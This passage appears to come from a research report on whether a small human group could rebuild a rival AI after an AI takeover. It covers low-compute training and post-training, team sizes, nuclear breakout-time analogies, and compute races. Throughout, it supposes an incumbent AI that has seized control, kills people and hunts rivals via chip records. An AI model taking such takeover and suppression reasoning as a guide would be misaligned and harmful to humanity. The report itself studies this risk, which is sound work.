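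MegaTrain keeps all of this in the computer's ordinary memory. The program copies one layer of the model to the AI chip, does that layer's arithmetic while copying the next layer, and then discards the first copy. It recalculates most intermediate results when it needs them instead of storing them. The computer's ordinary processor updates the weights. Because the AI chip holds only a small part of the model at a time, the size of the model is limited by the amount of ordinary memory, which costs a fraction as much per gigabyte as the chip's own memory.

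Yuan and colleagues trained a model with 120 billion weights on one H200 with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory. On another Nvidia chip of the same generation, they measured 2.84 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for a model with 7 billion weights and over 2.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> for one with 32 billion. Both speeds are more than a quarter of an H100's top speed. They also trained a model with 14 billion weights on an RTX 3090 at 341 tokens per second, using 104 gigabytes of ordinary memory.

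A group with one good chip can train a model that would otherwise need dozens, but it can't do so quickly. A common rule is to train on at least 20 tokens per weight. At 20, the single data-centre chip would take eight months to train a new model with 7 billion weights and nearly 16 years to train one with 32 billion. The gaming card would take 26 years to train one with 14 billion. All of these would be poor models by 2026 standards, because developers now use many times more than 20 tokens per weight. Yuan and colleagues present MegaTrain as a tool for adapting finished models, which takes far less data than training new ones.

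Groups can reduce the memory further by keeping the original weights fixed and training only a small set of added weights, so they need to store running averages for perhaps 1 percent as many weights. In 2023, Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington combined this with 4-bit compression and adapted a model with 65 billion weights on one card with 48 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits, a trillion-weight model would leave more than half the memory of 16 H100s free, so a small group could probably adapt one of the best open models this way, though full training would let it change the model more.

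### What it costs to improve a stored model

The simplest kind of post-training, fine-tuning, trains the model on examples of good answers. In distillation, a stronger model generates those examples. Reinforcement learning requires only a program that can score the model's own attempts against one another, without example answers.

A small amount of fine-tuning can improve a model substantially. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 hard problems with solutions written by a Google model. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. On 30 problems from a difficult American mathematics contest, the original model solved 8, and the fine-tuned model solved 17 when the researchers made it write out longer reasoning before answering.

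Covenant-72B began as a raw text predictor, so Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 14.8 billion tokens to make it follow instructions. This took about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, just over 1 percent of the original training compute.

The best-documented large case is DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek started from a model that solved about 16 percent of the same contest's problems on its first attempt, and reinforcement learning alone raised this to over 70 percent. DeepSeek says all of R1's post-training took about 147,000 chip-hours on a Chinese-market version of the H100, around 5 percent of the chip time used to train the underlying model. The table shows how long these examples would take on 16 H100s, at the speeds the developers achieved or, for Covenant-72B, at 40 percent of top speed. It also includes ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia experiment with unusually long reinforcement learning.

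| Post-training | Weights | Main method | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 32 billion | Distillation | 26 minutes |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Fine-tuning | 12 days |
| ProRL | 1.5 billion | Reinforcement learning | 6 weeks |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Reinforcement learning | 13 months, if memory allowed |

Training R1 at 12 bytes per weight takes 8 terabytes, which is more than the group's chips could hold. The group would have to keep most of it in ordinary memory or train only a small set of added weights. It would also go through failed runs before finding the right settings, and the figures for s1, ProRL and Covenant-72B don't include those runs.

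Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better than training from scratch. Most of the work is running the model to produce attempts, which each site can do alone, sending back only text. The attempts can come from a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. In 2025, Prime Intellect used more than 800 contributed machines to produce attempts for training INTELLECT-2, which has 32 billion weights. Those machines did four times as much computation as the ones updating the model. INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than the model it started from, which had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning.

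### New ability or better use of old ability

A model's test score can rise without the model learning to do anything new. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 276,500 mathematics problems. One pass through that data would take about 30 hours on the gaming card, if each problem and its answer came to 300 tokens. The model's score on other problems from the same collection rose from 33 to 89 percent. But many problems in the collection were reworded versions of others, and the researchers split it at random into training and test sets, so the model had probably seen close variants of most test questions. Part of the gain may also have come from learning to give answers in the expected form.

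Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for new ability more directly in a 2025 study of reinforcement learning. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. For a model that succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

A model with *p* = 1 percent will usually fail on its first attempt but has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The researchers found that models trained by reinforcement learning did much better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the original models caught up and then solved more problems. They concluded that the training had mostly made the model more likely to use methods it already had. It had also made the model's attempts less varied, so it missed some of the rarer solutions.

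This is unsurprising because, with this method, the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails and so gets the same score. INTELLECT-2's program discarded such problems.

ProRL is the best evidence to the contrary. It trained a small model for thousands of steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. On some of the puzzles, the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded regularly. The gains were largest on tasks where the original model was weakest. So reinforcement learning can probably build new skills if it goes on long enough and the model can earn partial credit or begin with easier versions of the task. Both studies used modest amounts of compute compared with what leading developers now use, so neither shows the limit of what reinforcement learning can do.

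For people with few chips, making a model more reliable is valuable even if it learns nothing new. If *p*, the chance that an attempt is right, rises from 1 to 60 percent, the group needs one or two attempts to get a right answer instead of a hundred. At a few tokens per second, that could cut the wait from a month to a few hours. With the less reliable model, somebody also has to pick the right answer out of the hundred, which may be impossible if no program can check it.

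Yue and colleagues found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, let models solve problems they could not solve before, because the teacher supplied methods that the student lacked. Survivors could use distillation to combine the strengths of several stored models.

The group would depend mainly on reinforcement learning to improve on its best stored model. It would most want to train the model to do AI research, but a program can only score an idea for a better training method by training a model with it. A long reinforcement learning run uses millions of attempts. If each test took one H100 an hour, 16 H100s could score about 140,000 attempts a year, and that would leave no chips to run the model or update its weights.

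## How many people, and how much know-how and data, would it take?

Chips and stored weights are of little use without people who know how to use them. A team of 11 trained a small model from scratch on gaming cards in 2026, using mostly public methods and data. Papers on the leading open models each list between about 170 and 560 contributors. A smaller team could probably repeat fully published work, especially with advice from a good stored model, but nobody has tested how small that team could be.

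### What anyone can look up

Developers that release a model's weights usually don't release its training data. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-recipe" for models whose developers release the data mixture, code and settings along with the weights, so that others can repeat the whole training run.

The most complete recipe of 2025 is for Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. The institute released the training text, the programs that cleaned it, the training and testing code, the logs, and saved copies of the model from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The largest version has 32 billion weights and took about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train. Its reasoning version roughly matched Qwen3-32B, a good open-weight model of the same size, on contest mathematics, but scored ten points lower on hard science questions.

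Some releases from 2026 are about as complete. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) covers every stage of training for a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion weights, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) lists public sources for all its training data. Outsiders can use such material without help from its creators. For *SwaFlow* (2026), another group trained a different kind of language model on Olmo 3's text and released 386 saved states, any of which others could load to continue training.

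The text itself is easy to store. The largest public collection is probably *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025), extracted from 7,200 terabytes of archived web pages in nearly 200 languages. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* covers 96 snapshots of the web. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) contains only text that is out of copyright or under a permissive licence.

| Collection | Tokens | Words, roughly | Disk space |
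|---|---|---|---|
| HPLT 3.0 | 30 trillion | 20 trillion | 50 terabytes |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 11 trillion | 44 terabytes |
| Olmo 3's pool for initial training | 9 trillion | 7 trillion | About 26 terabytes |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | 1.5 trillion | About 6 terabytes |

The word counts assume about three words for every four tokens, and somewhat fewer for HPLT because it covers many languages. The last two sizes assume about three bytes per token, as in FineWeb.

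A few large hard disks would hold any of these collections, but far fewer people are likely to have a copy of one than a copy of a good model. Downloading FineWeb over a home connection of 100 megabits per second takes 41 days. A group that didn't already have the text when the incumbent took control would have to find someone else's copy. A smaller collection could be enough, since the 1.4 trillion tokens that Luo and colleagues used would take up only about 4 terabytes.

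Public text also needs more cleaning. When fluent speakers checked samples of HPLT 3.0, they found leftovers such as menus and cut-off text in roughly 29 to 43 percent of the English documents.

### What companies keep secret

Training data is the biggest gap in the public record. Hugging Face points out that very little is known about how the developers of Llama 3 and Mixtral made their datasets, although anyone can download both models. This matters because better data appears to have saved more compute since 2019 than better model designs have.

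According to Luo and colleagues, open-weight developers also tend to withhold the order of the training examples and the complete training state, which includes the running averages stored alongside the weights. Without that state, a group can still train the model further, but it can't resume exactly where the developer stopped. Companies presumably also keep most of their failed experiments private, and a newcomer could have learned from those what not to try.

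A group with a copy of Kimi K3 would have a much better model than any it could make from a complete public recipe, but it wouldn't know exactly how Moonshot made Kimi K3.

### How many people it has taken

One person can train a very small model. Andrej Karpathy wrote most of nanochat, his cheap equivalent of GPT-2, by himself. Larger projects involve many more people.

| Project | People listed | Result |
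|---|---|---|
| Puro-2B | 11 | Open recipe, 2 billion weights |
| Olmo 3 | 67, of whom 30 were core contributors | Open recipe, 32 billion weights |
| Kimi K2 | 168 | Open weights, a trillion weights |
| Qwen3 | 177 | Open weights, several sizes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 199 | Open weights, 671 billion weights |
| GPT-5 | 470 | Closed |
| Llama 3 | 559 | Open weights, up to 405 billion weights |
| Gemini 1.5 | 1,135 | Closed |

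The Puro-2B team is the closest example of what survivors might manage. It trained its model on 24 RTX 5090 gaming cards for ten days and 96 for another week, for about $6,900. The model nearly matched Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model from 2024. 16 H100s could repeat the run in about a month, by the usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token. But the $6,900 covers only the final run, not the experiments that led to it, and the team borrowed its model design from Qwen3 and much of its software from Nvidia.

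Lists of contributors are a poor guide to the smallest workable team. They include people who helped for a week, and at big companies they may include people who worked on products or safety tests that survivors could skip. They also leave out the people who wrote the software and papers the project relied on.

The figures for the last six projects in the table come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues considered whether governments could keep track of AI researchers. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also quote David Luan, then head of an AI laboratory at Amazon, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very expensive training run. In announcing the same proposal, the MIRI Technical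 Governance Team said that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

The next table shows how many would be left if a takeover killed people at random.

| Group | Size today | If 1 in 100 people survive | If 1 in 10,000 survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| People Luan would trust with a huge run | Under 150 | 1 or 2 | Probably none |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 | 1 at most, probably |
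| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 | 7 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | About 10 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |

The deaths might not be random. Scher and colleagues think governments may be able to track a large share of the top researchers, and an incumbent could start with the names on published papers. It would have much more trouble finding everyone who once took an online machine learning course. The survivors' prospects may therefore depend on how far people with only basic knowledge could get by studying what the experts left behind.

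### Three physicists and a bomb

The United States ran an experiment on this question for nuclear weapons. In May 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. A third joined them in 1965. *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) put the total effort at three person-years over two and a half years, since the physicists mostly worked part-time.

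The physicists succeeded. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified records of the project, reports that Frank later told them their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to the one at Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, writes that the report caused a stir when it became public in 2003, because an official study had found essentially no secrets left in bomb design.

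The physicists thought they had two advantages over the wartime scientists at Los Alamos: they knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research. Survivors trying to build an AI would have both advantages. They would also have working code, which would help them much more than a book on explosives helped the physicists, because someone who runs Olmo 3's training program doesn't have to work out its design again.

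But Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, and said that these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They could also send written requests to senior laboratory staff, who stood in for the support teams that a real country would have. Even with this help, they expected in late 1965 to finish in a month or two but needed about another year.

They also produced only a design. The laboratory estimated that making the plutonium would take several hundred staff, plus a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million. For AI, the equivalent of the reactor is a supply of chips, so the experiment is weak evidence that a few clever people could build a rival AI without that supply.

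The physicists considered their design credible without a test. However, they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, though they thought further study might change their minds. A group building an AI would probably have similar trouble going beyond published work. It could repeat a known recipe with some confidence, but would need many experiments to develop a better one.

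### Skills that nobody writes down

In a 1995 article, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, skills people learn through practice and from one another and can't fully put into words. If every experienced designer died without training a successor, they thought, nuclear weapons would in effect be uninvented. People could still build them, but they would have to repeat much of the original invention.

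The National Security Archive's examples of such skills include the judgement of senior colleagues who review a design and the craft of shaping a blast wave. Frank thought stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but that understanding was much harder to pass on. His laboratory made the three physicists communicate in writing partly because an expert's raised eyebrow might have told them whether they were on the right track.

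This is consistent with the experiment's result, because the three people designed a bomb on paper, while MacKenzie and Spinardi were writing about everything it takes to make a weapon that its builders can trust.

Their argument is weaker for AI because so much of the skill is in software. A machinist's skill at shaping explosives is lost when the machinist dies, but an engineer who writes a faster training program leaves a file that anyone can run. Developers have also turned some of their judgement into software. Small models do no better than chance on many tests, so it is hard to tell from a small experiment whether a change has helped. Ettinger and colleagues studied how dozens of existing models scored, found measures that are sensitive even at small sizes, and published the resulting test suite, which a beginner can use without knowing how to build one.

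Large training runs still need people who can decide what to do when something goes wrong. Training and evaluating Olmo 3's main reasoning model took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including time lost to crashes. One stage of post-training should have taken about 18 hours but lasted several days because the cluster was unstable, and the reinforcement learning runs lost at least a day out of five. The team couldn't work out the post-training settings from theory, so it tried several and compared the results. Experienced people may find good settings in two attempts where a beginner needs ten. The extra attempts waste money on 1,024 chips, but on 16 chips, where the same 56 days of work would take ten years, a few bad guesses could use up the chips' working life.

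The Olmo team developed its methods on models with 7 billion weights or fewer and then quickly applied them to the larger one. A small group could do the same, making most of its mistakes on small models. It could also compare its progress with Olmo 3's published logs to see early whether a run was failing.

### Could a stored model replace the experts?

A good stored model would give a small group feedback, which the three physicists lacked. Frank wrote that they had no chance to explain and defend their work to a larger group of equally talented colleagues, which he considered vital. A stored model can read an error message, suggest causes and criticise a plan at any hour. Much of what it knows comes from papers and manuals, but developers also train models by having them attempt engineering tasks many thousands of times. The weights therefore contain some practical skill that nobody ever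 wrote down, and anyone can copy it. MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument relies on skill being lost when the people who have it die, which is no longer entirely true of programming.

Evidence from late 2026 suggests that such a model could replace many engineers but fewer research leaders. OpenAI's agents were good at monitoring training runs, so a group could probably leave much of the overnight monitoring to a similar model. The agents were much worse at writing complex code for running models. Survivors would need a lot of that code, because no published program would have been written for their odd mixture of old machines. The agents also had weak research judgement, which is what a group without experts would need the most help with.

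These results come from a company with its own best models and expert staff who chose the tasks and could catch mistakes. An open model would be some months behind, and beginners might not notice when it was wrong. A confident but mistaken answer about a setting could waste weeks of computing. Beginners could guard against this by asking several different models and testing each suggestion on a small run.

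The need for human experts could fall quickly. Barnett points out that if AI can automate AI research, restrictions on human researchers will achieve far less, because a model could improve training methods without them. For the same reason, an incumbent that killed every AI expert would gain little if one copy of such a model survived with enough chips. People would still have to replace failed power supplies and move servers, but a technician can do that with instructions from the model.

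### Food, safety and free time

A research team would also need food. An adult needs about 250 kilograms of grain a year for energy, so ten people would need about 25 tonnes for ten years, or roughly one lorryload, plus fats and vitamins. If they found such a store soon after the takeover and kept it dry, they could spend most of their time on research.

Without stored food, most of a community would have to farm. In societies that farm by hand, seven or eight workers in ten typically grow food, and the rest do all the other work, including building, medicine and defence. Perhaps one adult in ten could work full-time on AI. The table combines that guess with rough estimates of team size, based on the 11 people behind Puro-2B and the 30 core contributors to Olmo 3.

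| Task | Skilled people, with a good stored model to help | Adults in a community that farms by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Run a stored model | 1 or 2 | 10 to 20 |
| Improve a stored model by post-training | 3 to 5 | 30 to 50 |
| Train a small model from a published recipe | 5 to 10 | 50 to 100 |
| Train something like Olmo 3 | 10 to 30 | 100 to 300 |

The table has no row for a model better than any stored one, because building one would take new research, and nobody knows how many people that research would need.

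The skilled people would also have to clean the hundreds of solar panels that power 16 H100s, replace inverters and keep the servers cool. A team of three could lose much of its time to this, and a single illness could stop the project. Larger communities can spare people for repairs and train replacements, but they are easier to find. An incumbent AI could see several hundred people's fields, and the panels beside them, from the air. Guards might keep out thieves, but they would be little protection against such an AI.

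## What do nuclear latency and breakout time suggest about rebuilding AI?

People with chips, stored weights and enough skill could build an AI but might not have done so yet. Nuclear specialists have studied the same position for decades, because many countries could make a bomb but haven't. They ask how long such a country would need to make one, and whether being close to a bomb makes it safer or leads others to attack it.

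### Countries that could build a bomb

Nuclear latency measures how quickly a country could build a nuclear weapon if it decided to, starting from the technology it has now. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguishes latency from self-sufficiency, the ability to build a weapon without outside help. No country has ever built one without such help, and even the United States and the Soviet Union relied on foreign scientists or spies.

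The hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Sagan criticises researchers who instead scored countries on general industry, such as steel, chemicals and car making. One of their indexes rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before North Korea tested a bomb.

*Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Between 1939 and 2012, 31 countries developed this capacity, and only 10 of them went on to build nuclear weapons. The other 21 include Japan, Brazil and the Netherlands. Some had only a small laboratory plant, so fewer came close to building a bomb. According to a review by Lodgaard, Fuhrmann's later book counts ten countries without nuclear weapons that could make enough material for at least one bomb.

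### How officials estimate breakout time

Breakout time usually means the time a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that it depends on how fast the country can enrich uranium, how much it has in stock, and how far it has already enriched that stock. In simplified form:

breakout time = (work needed for one bomb − work already done on the stock) / work done per week

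If a bomb took 50 weeks of work and the stock already contained 49 of them, one week would remain.

Iran is the best-documented case. Its 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers restricted its enrichment plants and limited its stock to 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. Under those limits, US officials estimated a breakout time of at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. By March 2022 the estimate was as little as one week, and in May 2025 it was "probably less than one week". The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Weapons typically use about 90 percent, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60 percent. Breakout time fell partly because of this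 stock and partly because Iran had installed more and better centrifuges.

A country with enough material still has to turn it into a weapon. US officials thought this would take Iran about a year, both in 2015 and in April 2022. Over that period, breakout time, the time needed to produce the material, fell about 50-fold, from about a year to a week. But a finished bomb would still have taken about a year, even if Iran had worked on the material and the weapon at the same time. General Mark Milley, then the top US military officer, gave a shorter figure of "several months" in 2023 but didn't explain his assumptions.

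The one-year estimate also covered only the plants that Iran had declared, although the US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. That worry was reasonable, since 21 of the 31 countries in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data had built at least one plant in secret.

Estimates are much less reliable for countries further from a bomb. Sagan reviews a 1977 study that allowed one year for a country with fissile material, four for a country with only a reactor, and at least six for a country with neither. He thinks the last figure looks especially low. A 2005 study found that 18 countries had shown interest in enriching uranium with centrifuges, that seven had succeeded, and that production took 14 years on average. Sagan concludes that a general measure of latency is probably "a chimera", because two countries with the same technology can take very different lengths of time.

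### Iran in late 2026

Outsiders can no longer calculate a reliable breakout time for Iran. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025 and began a larger campaign in February 2026. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has not let inspectors return to any site bombed in 2025. The inspectors also don't know the exact location of another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, or whether it contains nuclear material.

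The figure of 440.9 kilograms is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026), the agency can't establish how much uranium there is now or where it is. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites experts who think Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs after further processing. Iran's foreign minister says the uranium is under rubble and that Iran has no plan to recover it. US and Iranian officials say enrichment has not resumed, and in a June 2026 memorandum with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon* reports an estimate based on US intelligence, and its 9 to 12 months is close to the older figure of a year for the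 weapon itself. The Congressional Research Service calls the current official timeline unclear.

### A breakout time for AI

A similar estimate for AI would be

time = finding and assembling chips + (training needed − training already done) / computing speed + testing.

Stored weights are comparable to partly enriched uranium because a developer has already done much of the work. The equivalent of building the weapon is testing, which here includes failed runs, checks on what the model can do, and the software that lets it act.

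The table compares two groups that have stored weights, one with a single gaming card and the other with 1,500 H100-equivalents. The training times assume the same speeds as before, with the card about 13 times slower than one H100.

| Step | One gaming card | 1,500 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Find and assemble the hardware | None | Days if it is all in one building, six months at one server a day |
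| Start a stored model | Under a day | Under a day |
| Repeat DeepSeek-R1's post-training | 220 years, if memory allowed | 4 days |
| Train a new model the size of DeepSeek-R1 | 4,200 years | 77 days |
| Repeat a very large run of today (5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) | 530,000 years | 26 years, too long for the chips to finish |

The owner of the gaming card could have a small AI working on the first day, but it would have been 6 to 12 months behind the best when its developer released it. A short round of fine-tuning like s1's would take about four days. Reinforcement learning on the scale of ProRL, which used a tiny model, would take about 25 years. The owner would therefore have a very short breakout time for an AI they already had, but almost no prospect of getting a much better one unless somebody had published the low-compute method that Byrnes expects.

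The larger group would spend most of its time on other things than training. Its chips would come in about 188 servers. Suppose it collected one a day, trained a model like DeepSeek-R1 from nothing, and then needed two months for testing, which is a guess:

188 + 77 + 60 = 325 days.

If it had the weights of the model that DeepSeek started from, it would need only the post-training:

188 + 4 + 60 = 252 days.

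The stored weights would make training almost 20 times faster but shorten the total time by less than a quarter. Iran's uranium stockpile had a similarly limited effect because it did not speed up work on the weapon itself.

DeepSeek-R1 is also a weak target, because a copy of Kimi K3 would already be better. How much a stored model helps depends on how far it is from one that could challenge the incumbent. Suppose the best stored model took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, and that further training simply added to this. If a rival needed 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the 1,500 chips could do the remaining work in about six months, whereas starting from nothing would take over three years. If a rival needed 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the stored model would only shorten the job from 26 years to 24. Nobody knows whether the weights of 2026 are close to a rival AI, whereas Iran's 60 percent uranium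 was certainly close to what a bomb needs.

### Where the comparison holds

Nuclear weapons and large AI models both depend on a physical product that few factories can make, fissile material in one case and advanced chips in the other, so knowing how to build them is not enough. In 2004 the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that by some estimates 40 or more countries knew how to make nuclear weapons but would still need the fissile material. Sagan found that many people who repeated the remark left out the need for material. Greenpeace, for instance, claimed that 35 to 40 countries could build weapons within several months. It would be the same mistake to treat everyone with basic knowledge of AI as a potential builder of a rival.

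Since few companies produce the chips, a search for rivals could also start with those companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments check one another's AI work by tracking chips from the factory onwards, partly because secret data centres may be hard to detect. An incumbent could do the same with the manufacturers' sales records.

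In both cases, too, having the means doesn't imply using them. Two thirds of the countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants never built a bomb, and most owners of a good graphics card would never try to build a rival AI. But the nuclear record may lead us to expect too much restraint, because those governments had treaties to keep, allies to protect them and trade to lose. People who had just lost control of their world to an AI would have far less reason to hold back.

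### Where it breaks down

Inspectors can add up the uranium they find and see whether any is missing, because moving it leaves less behind. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so there is no total to check against. Accounting for uranium is the easier problem, but Iran's unverified stock shows that it is still hard.

Chips also have many more ordinary uses than enrichment plants do. About 40 percent of the plants in Fuhrmann and Tkach's data were purely civilian, and RSIS (2026) reports that more countries are considering their own enrichment plants in case fuel supplies from abroad fail. But the data contain only 241 plants from more than 70 years, and each attracts attention from foreign governments, while millions of people own gaming cards without attracting any.

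Small computers are hard to detect as well. A gaming PC running a model uses about as much electricity as a small heater, and from outside the house it looks the same as one running a game. A cluster of 1,500 H100s is much easier to find, because it would draw about 2.1 megawatts with cooling and the group would have to move nearly 200 servers to build it.

The amount of fissile material needed for a bomb stays nearly constant, so officials could use roughly the same target for Iran in 2015 and in 2025. But the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. If better methods cut that requirement threefold a year for five more years before a takeover, the 26-year run in the table would take 40 days on the same 1,500 chips. If they cut it 1.6-fold a year, the run would take two and a half years. After a takeover, the requirement would probably fall much more slowly.

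An incumbent would also struggle to decide how much hardware is too much. Officials know roughly how much uranium one bomb takes. Barnett points out that nobody knows what abilities an AI will have before it is trained, or how to tell whether a model is good enough to start building dangerous successors. Governments might discover such a threshold only after someone had crossed it. A superintelligence might understand the threshold much better, but if it didn't, it would have a reason to set a very low limit on hardware.

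Delay would help the incumbent in one respect, because chips don't last as long as enriched uranium. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but in 2002 it still had at least 450 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was practically as useful as ever. Survivors' chips would keep failing, so a group that waited 20 years to build a rival AI might no longer be able to.

### Does latency deter attack or invite it?

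Some scholars think that latency protects a country because its enemies may fear that an attack would make it build a bomb. Fuhrmann and Tkach found that latent countries were nearly 40 percent less likely than others to be the target of a military dispute, in data from 1945 to 2000. They call the evidence preliminary, and it doesn't establish that latency was the cause. Fuhrmann later concluded in *Influence Without Arms* that latency strengthens deterrence but can also set off conflicts and arms races. NSI's *Influence Without Arms* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, adds that the benefits go mainly to countries with restrained programmes, while those actively seeking weapons risk preventive strikes.

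Other scholars see mostly danger in latency. Mehta and Whitlark conclude from a statistical study, *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, that "latency invites coercion without producing deterrence". Volpe (2023), in *Leveraging Latency*, examines countries that tried to win concessions by threatening to build a bomb. Some succeeded, but many failed. He argues that a country with too little technology can't make its threat believable, while one with too much can't convince others it will keep a promise not to build.

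Iran has since tested these theories. According to War on the Rocks, its former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani said in 2005 that attacking Iran "would be foolhardy" once it had mastered the production of nuclear fuel. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, studied what happened when Iran tried to use this capability as a deterrent. In late 2023 the risk that Iran would expand its programme probably helped restrain the United States. In the spring of 2024 Iranian officials openly threatened to build a bomb if Israel attacked certain targets. Israel attacked anyway, and Iran made fewer such threats as the danger grew. Brewer infers that Iran's leaders had come to think the threats invited attack.

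By Fuhrmann's criteria, Iran should have deterred an attack. It could make fissile material, it had a lot at stake, and its leaders had not clearly decided to build a weapon. Brewer thinks deterrence failed because Iran's programme worried its enemies and was exposed enough that they were tempted to attack it, while its missiles and allied militias had proved weak. Israel also had very good intelligence, so it could expect to strike before Iran finished a bomb. This is only one case, and Brewer attributes Israel's decision partly to a change of US president.

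Survivors of an AI takeover would resemble Iran in 2025 more than Japan. They would be much weaker than the incumbent AI and would have no powerful ally to urge it to hold back. They would also face an extreme form of Volpe's problem, because even if they promised not to build a rival, they could never prove that they had deleted every copy of a model. Openly threatening to build one would therefore probably make them less safe. Staying hidden might protect them better, since the incumbent couldn't be sure of stopping a programme it hadn't found.

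The nuclear record is more encouraging about what an attacker does next. Most latent countries were never attacked for their latency. Israel targeted the bottleneck when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. In Iran it also killed scientists and commanders, but it did not try to kill everyone who might one day learn to enrich uranium. Governments have moral and political reasons for such restraint that an AI might not share. They also had a practical reason, since destroying a few large plants could set a programme back by years. An incumbent would have that practical reason only if a rival AI required a large cluster of chips.

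## Could a small group's AI compete with one already in control?

A group with a large cluster might build an AI as good as the best of 2026 that still couldn't threaten the incumbent or bargain with it. Whether it could depends on how capable it is relative to the incumbent, which would probably have far more chips and better methods. A much weaker AI could still matter in some circumstances, mostly early on, while the incumbent depends on people for its electricity and chips.

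### Better methods help both sides

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model than before, which helps those with the biggest budgets too. They write the relationship as

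performance = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(money))

where *f*<sub>h</sub> converts money into computation and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts computation into performance. Better chips improve *f*<sub>h</sub>, and better methods improve *f*<sub>a</sub>, the only one of the two that survivors could improve.

Pilz and colleagues imagine a large company, a smaller one and an individual, each with a constant budget. The large company reaches a new ability first and the individual reaches it last. By then, the large company has gone well beyond it. In Scher and Thiergart's example, if the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s in 2022 would take only about 1,000 in 2024. But anyone who still had 10,000 could by then train a model that would have taken 90,000 in 2022.

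Suppose a group has 16 H100s and the incumbent has 16 million, about a third of the world's current stock. If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, the group would need 6 years to be able to train what the incumbent can train now. It would need 13 years if efficiency tripled each year, and 29 years if it grew 1.6-fold. The incumbent could also use that time to improve its own AI.

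A breakthrough by the group would do little to change this. If it found a method that cut the compute requirement a thousandfold, and the incumbent didn't have it, the group's 16 chips would do the work of 16,000. The incumbent would still be ahead by a factor of a thousand. If the incumbent had the method too, it would be ahead by a factor of a million again. The incumbent would also have a good chance of finding the method first, since it could run a million experiments for each one the group ran.

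The group probably couldn't copy the incumbent's methods either, because the incumbent would have no reason to publish them. Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone benefits from each improvement, but then point out that leading developers increasingly keep theirs secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023.

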